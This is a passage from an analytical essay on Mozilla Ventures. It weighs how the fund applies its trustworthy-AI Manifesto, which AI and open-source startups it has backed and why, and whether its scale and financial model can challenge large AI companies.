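Lark is a deliberately difficult example, but the two questions cause problems in ordinary cases too. A startup can very easily meet the "one or more" standard by claiming principle 3, on enriching lives. Even a company that makes its money from targeted advertising could cite principle 9, on the benefits of commercial involvement.

A strict reading of "harm none" might have excluded Secure AI Labs, since any new use of medical records brings some risk to privacy. It could even count against a startup for succeeding, because attracting hundreds of millions of users concentrates power in one company, while principle 6 favours decentralised participation. The fund plainly doesn't read the question this way, since it hopes to find the next Firefox. In practice it must tolerate small harms and reject serious ones, but the Manifesto contains no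 criteria for telling them apart.

In Mozilla's 2020 white paper, which drew on 84 AI ethics frameworks, Ricks and Surman acknowledged that people who share broad principles can still take opposed actions. For example, one person who cares about privacy might welcome a secure research platform for patient data, while another might want the records never to leave the hospital.

Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, observed that AI ethics principles often fail to lead to action in government policy too. She looked for remedies in how the European Union's expert group had developed its guidelines for trustworthy AI, the source of Mozilla's term. An investor has an easier task than a government, because it can question each founder and doesn't have to write a rule that covers everybody. Still, the Manifesto was meant to inspire. Alongside the text, Mozilla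 calls on people and organisations to embed the Manifesto's "aspirations" in technology, and there is no obvious point at which a startup has met an aspiration.

The best reply to the objection is that a more precise test would not work on companies this young. Mozilla's *Privacy Not Included* guide examined the privacy and security of more than 2,000 products, apps and platforms from 2017 to 2024, and in 2023 it found that all 25 of the major car manufacturers collected and shared drivers' data. Its reviewers had finished products to study, but a pre-seed startup may have only a prototype, a handful of users and a privacy policy copied from another website. A checklist would mostly reward the founders with the tidiest paperwork. At that stage, it is more useful for an investor to learn how the founders think, for example what they would do if their largest customer asked for data that users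 had not agreed to share.

This is a good argument for using judgement, but judgement can favour founders who already talk like Mozilla, whatever they go on to build. It may also come too early. In 2022, Surman wanted startups with Mozilla's values "baked in from day one". But Mozilla says in the same 2025 article that responsible products "aren't always 'born'" and more commonly develop through gradual improvements, including changes that consumers and regulators demand. If the later view is right, what the fund does after it invests matters at least as much as which startups it picks, and the unpublished side letters may matter more than the screening.

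Mozilla Ventures could use judgement and still record how it reached its decisions. It does not appear to have published a scorecard, weights for the principles, a threshold for acceptable harm, or an example of a company it turned down on mission grounds. Some of this is reasonable, since naming a rejected startup could damage it and few venture funds explain their decisions in public. But outsiders most need to know about the rejections. If every company that passed the ordinary review also passed the mission filter, the filter did not change what the fund invested in. Even an anonymous count of promising businesses that Mozilla refused because of the Manifesto would show whether the filter had any effect.

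## What the thesis has selected

Mozilla Ventures had invested in three companies when Mozilla announced the fund in November 2022. The fund had invested in at least seven by June 2023, when Mozilla (2023) announced an investment in the AI monitoring company Fiddler. Nanabhay put the total at over 45 in the 2024 annual report, Mozilla counted 10 new companies in 2025, and Storyboard18 reported more than 55 in January 2026. The fund has announced several investments since then, but its home page had no newer total in November 2026. These figures count investments made, so they don't show how many companies are still in business.

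Mozilla's individual investments are probably small. Mozilla did not disclose how much it put into Fiddler, but if the fund had spread its initial $35 million evenly over 55 companies, each would have received about $640,000. The real average may well be lower, since venture funds usually reserve some money for fees and later rounds.

### Governance, openness and neglected languages

In the annual report, Nanabhay explained the AI investments by what each company contributes. Credo AI, Fiddler and Holistic AI work on governance, helping organisations keep track of their AI systems and the risks they carry. Trail, Themis AI, Vera and Truepic make technical tools for training, deploying and managing AI. Armilla AI offers insurance, which is an unusual way to support trustworthy AI, but an insurer has a reason to inspect the systems it covers closely because it loses money when they fail.

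Fiddler shows how strongly the white paper influenced this group. Its customers use its software to monitor their AI models and find out why a model made a particular prediction. Nanabhay said at the time that Fiddler and the fund shared a vision of AI that prioritises fairness and explainability, and Mozilla described the fund's mission as "largely modeled" on the white paper. Fiddler addresses the complexity of machine learning, one of the causes of opacity that the white paper lists, but does little about another, corporate secrecy. A bank can use Fiddler's software to learn why its model refused a loan, but the applicant learns only what the bank chooses or is legally required to disclose.

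Nanabhay gave a different reason for backing Flower AI, Probabl, Nous Research and Answer.AI, which was to push back against big technology companies and their closed AI. Probabl grew out of scikit-learn, a widely used open source library for machine learning, and Nous Research develops open source AI. Flower fits the thesis best because it makes an open source system for federated learning, the technique the white paper recommended for training a model on data that stays where it is. Its system directly serves privacy, open source and decentralisation (principles 4, 6 and 7).

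By June 2025, Mozilla counted more than ten open source AI companies in the portfolio and gave Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as its example. Surman had cited Hugging Face in 2022 as a company that put people before profits. The company was already well past its seed stage by then, so the fund seems to have invested under its exception for older companies with a strong mission.

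Lelapa AI and Pindo work on languages and regions that large companies have neglected. Lelapa builds African language models that need relatively little computing power. According to Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment*, it treats language data as cultural property, and its licences, which draw on Māori ideas of data sovereignty, are meant to ensure that the communities behind the data benefit from it. This comes close to solving the problem illustrated by the hypothetical Lark, which took people's voice messages without asking. But licences that protect speakers usually restrict how others can use the data, so Lelapa fits the pledge on including everyone better than it fits the strictest idea of openness.

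Pindo makes communication products for East Africa. In 2026, Mozilla Ventures reported that Pindo had helped I&M Bank launch Rwanda's first AI banking agent that speaks Kinyarwanda. Pindo also fits the inclusion pledge well. Its founder, Remy Muhire, is a former Mozilla fellow who worked on Common Voice. That history gave the fund unusually good information about the founder of a young company, but it also illustrates how a fund that relies on judgement can end up favouring people it already knows.

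### Adaption, Union.ai and Galtea

The fund has explained its more recent investments more fully. Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy founded Adaption after working at the AI company Cohere. The company aims to build models that keep learning without expensive retraining or elaborate prompts. Fortune (2026) reported that Emergence Capital Partners led Adaption's $50 million seed round and that Mozilla Ventures was among the six other investors.

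Mozilla Ventures' *Everything Intelligent Adapts* argues that the industry's formula of bigger models, more data and more computing power has brought diminishing returns and concentrated control in a few laboratories. If models become cheap to adapt, a regional hospital or a nonprofit that works in local languages could own a specialised one. Hooker also led Aya, a project in which 3,000 researchers built AI for 101 languages. All this fits decentralisation (principle 6) and the inclusion pledge. The fit with open source is looser, because Mozilla Ventures cites a shared belief in "open, community-driven technology" but mentions no commitment by Adaption to release its models or code.

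Much of the argument is a technical forecast that could be wrong. In *Mozilla President*, an opinion article from June 2026, Surman (2026) observed that new AI capabilities were emerging almost weekly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the large laboratories are running out of room to improve. If scaling keeps producing gains, Adaption becomes a worse investment while the concentration of power that worries Mozilla increases, so Mozilla's mission and its financial interests would conflict.

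Adaption has since introduced AutoScientist, which automates fine-tuning so that models pick up particular skills quickly. This could help small organisations, as Mozilla hopes. But it also automates part of AI research, which makes it more serious that the white paper leaves out the risk of losing control over AI. An investor would also want to ask who might use AutoScientist to give a model dangerous skills.

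Union.ai is a better match for open source. It sells a commercial platform based on Flyte, an open source program first developed at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Flyte handles orchestration, which means it runs the many steps of an AI system in the right order, records them and recovers when one fails. More than 3,500 companies use it, according to Mozilla Ventures' *Building the Infrastructure AI Actually Needs*. The fund invested in a Series A round led by the venture firm NEA. Mozilla counts the company among its ten new investments of 2025, although the fund did not explain its reasons until February 2026.

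The first of those reasons is reliability. AI systems often break when they move from a trial to real use, and Union.ai makes the failures easier to find and repair. The fund also argues that this helps accountability, because auditors will struggle with a system whose operators cannot monitor it or reconstruct what it did. The argument is sound, but records only make an audit possible, and someone still has to want one. Flyte would run a system that discriminates against loan applicants as dependably as a fair one.

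Galtea has the most commercial rationale of the three. It spun out of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in 2024 and tests AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, by simulating users who make unusual or hostile requests. ImpactAlpha's *Barcelona’s Galtea raises $3.2 million to ensure AI agents are trustworthy* describes a large financial institution whose customer support agent failed more than 2,000 tests linked to seven critical vulnerabilities. The failure rate was 12 times what the institution's own testing had found. By Galtea's own account, its customers have cut validation costs by 71% on average.

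Mozilla Ventures' *Building the Evaluation Layer for AI Agents* focuses on the founders' experience, the shortage of affordable test data and the confidence businesses need before deploying an agent. It describes Galtea's work as infrastructure for trustworthy AI. Security testing serves principle 4, since an insecure agent could expose a bank's customers. But quality testing mostly establishes whether an agent does what its owner wants, so an agent that a company designed to talk customers out of a refund could pass every test.

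The announcements for Adaption, Union.ai, Galtea and Fiddler never mention the Manifesto. The fund's home page connects it only to the portfolio as a whole, so readers have to work out which principle applies to each company. Perhaps the partners consider the principles in private and leave them out of blog posts for a business audience. In public, though, "trustworthy AI" has largely replaced the Manifesto as the stated reason for an investment, and the term sometimes means only AI that works reliably.

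### Why so many sell to businesses

Fiddler, Union.ai and Galtea all sell to other businesses, as does heylogin from the first group of investments, while the white paper was about consumer technology. The fund also backs consumer technology. Its portfolio includes the consumer app Block Party and Germ Network, the first private messaging app to use Messaging Layer Security, an encryption standard that Mozilla helped write. Era, which joined the portfolio in 2026, makes a software platform for AI gadgets. Still, most of the AI companies whose selection Mozilla has explained at length sell to businesses.

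Nanabhay's defence is that a supplier like Fiddler can have an "outsized influence" because it works with many AI companies. This is plausible, since if a hundred companies use the same tool to look for bias, investing in that tool may reach more people than investing in a popular app. Selling software to businesses also removes the need to rely on advertising and personal data, which was one of the white paper's main worries about consumer companies.

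The weakness is that the supplier has little say over what its customers do. A monitoring company can show a lender that its model treats two groups differently, but the lender can take its business elsewhere if the company insists on a remedy. Pindo's work for I&M Bank is easier to defend, because the bank's customers use the product directly and benefit from speaking their own language. For a company further from the public, an investor would need to know who its customers are and what they changed after using the product. Download figures, such as the 80 million that Mozilla Ventures cites for Flyte, measure only a tool's popularity.

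### Openness as a business strategy

Fifty founders from 30 portfolio companies met for three days at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona in November 2025. They discussed, among other things, how openness can work as a business strategy. Mozilla then published a report with 16 essays.

By Mozilla's account, the founders described open source as the basis for trust and adoption, and community as their "moat", investors' term for whatever stops a rival from taking a company's customers. A rival can copy Flyte's code in minutes, but would find it harder to gather thousands of engineers who know the program, report its faults and build their own systems around it. Founders warned that such a community takes years to develop, and that a company must be clear about what it is sharing, whether that is a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its data or control over the project.

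They also said they are held back because large organisations tend to buy from the biggest cloud companies, a choice nobody gets fired for. To compete, an open source startup needs the reliable software, access controls and audit logs that a buyer would expect from any other vendor. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* draws the same lesson from history, that openness wins when it is the better deal and not just the more principled choice.

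This testimony is useful, but it is weak evidence because Mozilla chose these founders, owns part of their companies and published the report. Any portfolio company that had already failed was also unlikely to send anyone to Barcelona. The advice to choose "aligned investors" serves Mozilla's interests, since Mozilla advertises itself as one. Experience elsewhere is more mixed. Elastic's community, for example, was not enough to protect it from competition, and the company restricted the licence on its popular search software in 2021 after Amazon had built a competing service on it.

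The open source companies in the portfolio face another risk they can't control. Many tools for open AI are valuable only while somebody releases good open models, and training those models costs far more than a seed-stage company can raise. Mozilla acknowledges in its 2025 strategy that the strategy would be obsolete or outflanked if large technology companies and Chinese developers stopped releasing open models and no public alternative appeared.

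### Results against the fund's four roles

Under Mozilla's strategy, the fund is meant to establish Mozilla's credibility as a responsible tech investor, to spot trends, talent and partners, to build a community of founders, and over time to replenish and ideally increase Mozilla's reserves.

The fund clearly has the credibility to get into competitive deals. It also invested again in Fiddler, which raised a $30 million Series C (Associated Press, *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C*, 2026). But other firms led all five rounds it publicised in early 2026 (Fiddler, Adaption, Union.ai, Galtea and Era). That matters because the thesis began with Surman's complaint that founders with the right values struggle to find capital. Impact investors ask about "additionality", meaning whether their money made something happen that would not have happened otherwise. Adaption would almost certainly have raised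 its $50 million without Mozilla. The case for additionality is stronger for companies like Pindo and Lelapa, which work in markets that most venture funds ignore, though Mozilla has not shown that either had trouble raising money elsewhere.

There are decent examples of the radar at work. The fund's team came across Galtea on a visit to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and got to know its founders at the Mozilla Festival. The fund has met other startups through a partnership with the investment firm Betaworks on its AI accelerators. Another portfolio company, Filament, worked with Mozilla Builders on a toolkit that lets developers use code written in Rust, a programming language that originated at Mozilla, in mobile apps. The 2025 strategy also included plans for several experiments with Flower, on federated training and on ways for people to share data with developers by consent. However,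 the radar is useful only if Mozilla acts on what it finds, and Mozilla admits in the same strategy that it has been slow to turn ideas into results.

The community is the easiest of the four to observe. Besides the founders' meeting, Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Ventures Startups* announced 15 sessions and 17 booths for portfolio companies at the 2025 festival. Five of the companies took part in the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. These events show that founders find the network worth their time. It is harder to tell whether the network has helped them win customers or stick to their values, and essays by the founders aren't enough to establish it.

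It is too early to judge the fund's financial role. The fund planned its full start for early 2023, so a life of 10 to 12 years would end between 2033 and 2035. A later funding round like Fiddler's may raise the value of Mozilla's shares on paper, but the fund gets cash only when it sells them. Mozilla's main financial targets for 2028 exclude investment returns, so meeting them would show little about the fund.

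The fund's financial interests could also conflict with its mission when a startup is sold. Startup investors often make their money when a larger company buys the startup, and the most likely buyers in AI include the companies Mozilla wants to challenge. If one of them bought Flower, the fund might earn its best return while the open ecosystem lost one of its most useful members. As a small shareholder, Mozilla probably could not stop the sale.

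It is unclear whether Mozilla Ventures is raising more money. Mozilla's strategy refers to "Fund I", which implies that it expects a second. In January 2026, Storyboard18 described the fund as seeking additional capital, while Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance'* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report, described it as only exploring the idea. ImpactAlpha still called it a $35 million fund when it covered Galtea's round.

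### The "rebel alliance" and the question of scale

The CNBC report covered a broader plan. On 27 January 2026 Mozilla published its annual report, which included Surman's call for "a rebel alliance of sorts" to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Mozilla counts engineers, activists, volunteers, its own staff and founders from the portfolio companies Trail, Skej, Germ Network, Koodos and Jozu as part of this alliance.

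Mozilla's total reserves are roughly $1.4 billion, the figure many headlines put behind the alliance. This is not the fund's capital, and Mozilla has not committed all of it to AI, as one Slashdot reader pointed out. Storyboard18 wrote that Mozilla would use part of the reserves for companies, nonprofits and its own projects. The annual budget is a better guide to its AI spending. *Mozilla Invests $1.4B to Build an AI ‘Rebel Alliance’* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026, with 80% for core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird and 20%, or about $130 million, for open source AI. Mozilla Ventures receives only part of that $130 million.

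Critics said this was far too little. By then, OpenAI had raised over 1,700 times the fund's initial capital, and Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion. The gap has widened since. Surman conceded to CNBC that Mozilla could not compete on spending and would have to take a long-term approach. He said the alternative to the big companies is "a lot of small pieces that add up". In a response quoted by PC Gamer, Mozilla said its assets are meant to help a whole ecosystem grow.

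This reply is reasonable for software tools, where a small team can build something that thousands of companies adopt, as Flyte shows. It is much less convincing for the most capable models, because a laboratory cannot assemble one from many small investments. A developer who wants to avoid the large companies needs a model, somewhere to run it, tools to manage it and a way to test it, and these have to work together. If any of them is missing, the developer may go back to a closed service.

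The other common objection came from people who use Firefox. Several Slashdot readers accused Mozilla of neglecting its browser and wasting its reserves on AI. They are a vocal, unrepresentative group, but Mozilla partly agrees with them in its 2025 strategy, which says that people widely see Firefox and Thunderbird as outdated. The strategy also says Mozilla wants other sources of income because search provides about 85% of its revenue and it expects generative AI to shrink the market for search advertising. The fund can't solve that problem soon because venture investments take a long time to pay out. Closing the fund would also do little for Firefox, since its entire initial capital, which it invests over several years, equals about 5% of what Mozilla planned to spend in 2026 alone.

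By June 2026 Surman was looking to governments for some of the missing scale. He praised Canada's AI strategy and the European Union's plans to support open source, including new guidelines for what public bodies buy. He also noted that the United States had suspended access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, which alarmed governments and companies abroad. A customer that runs an open model on its own machines can't be cut off in that way. If public bodies start to choose open technology on those grounds, even when it is not yet the cheapest or the best, Mozilla's startups would gain large customers, which a small venture fund can't give them.
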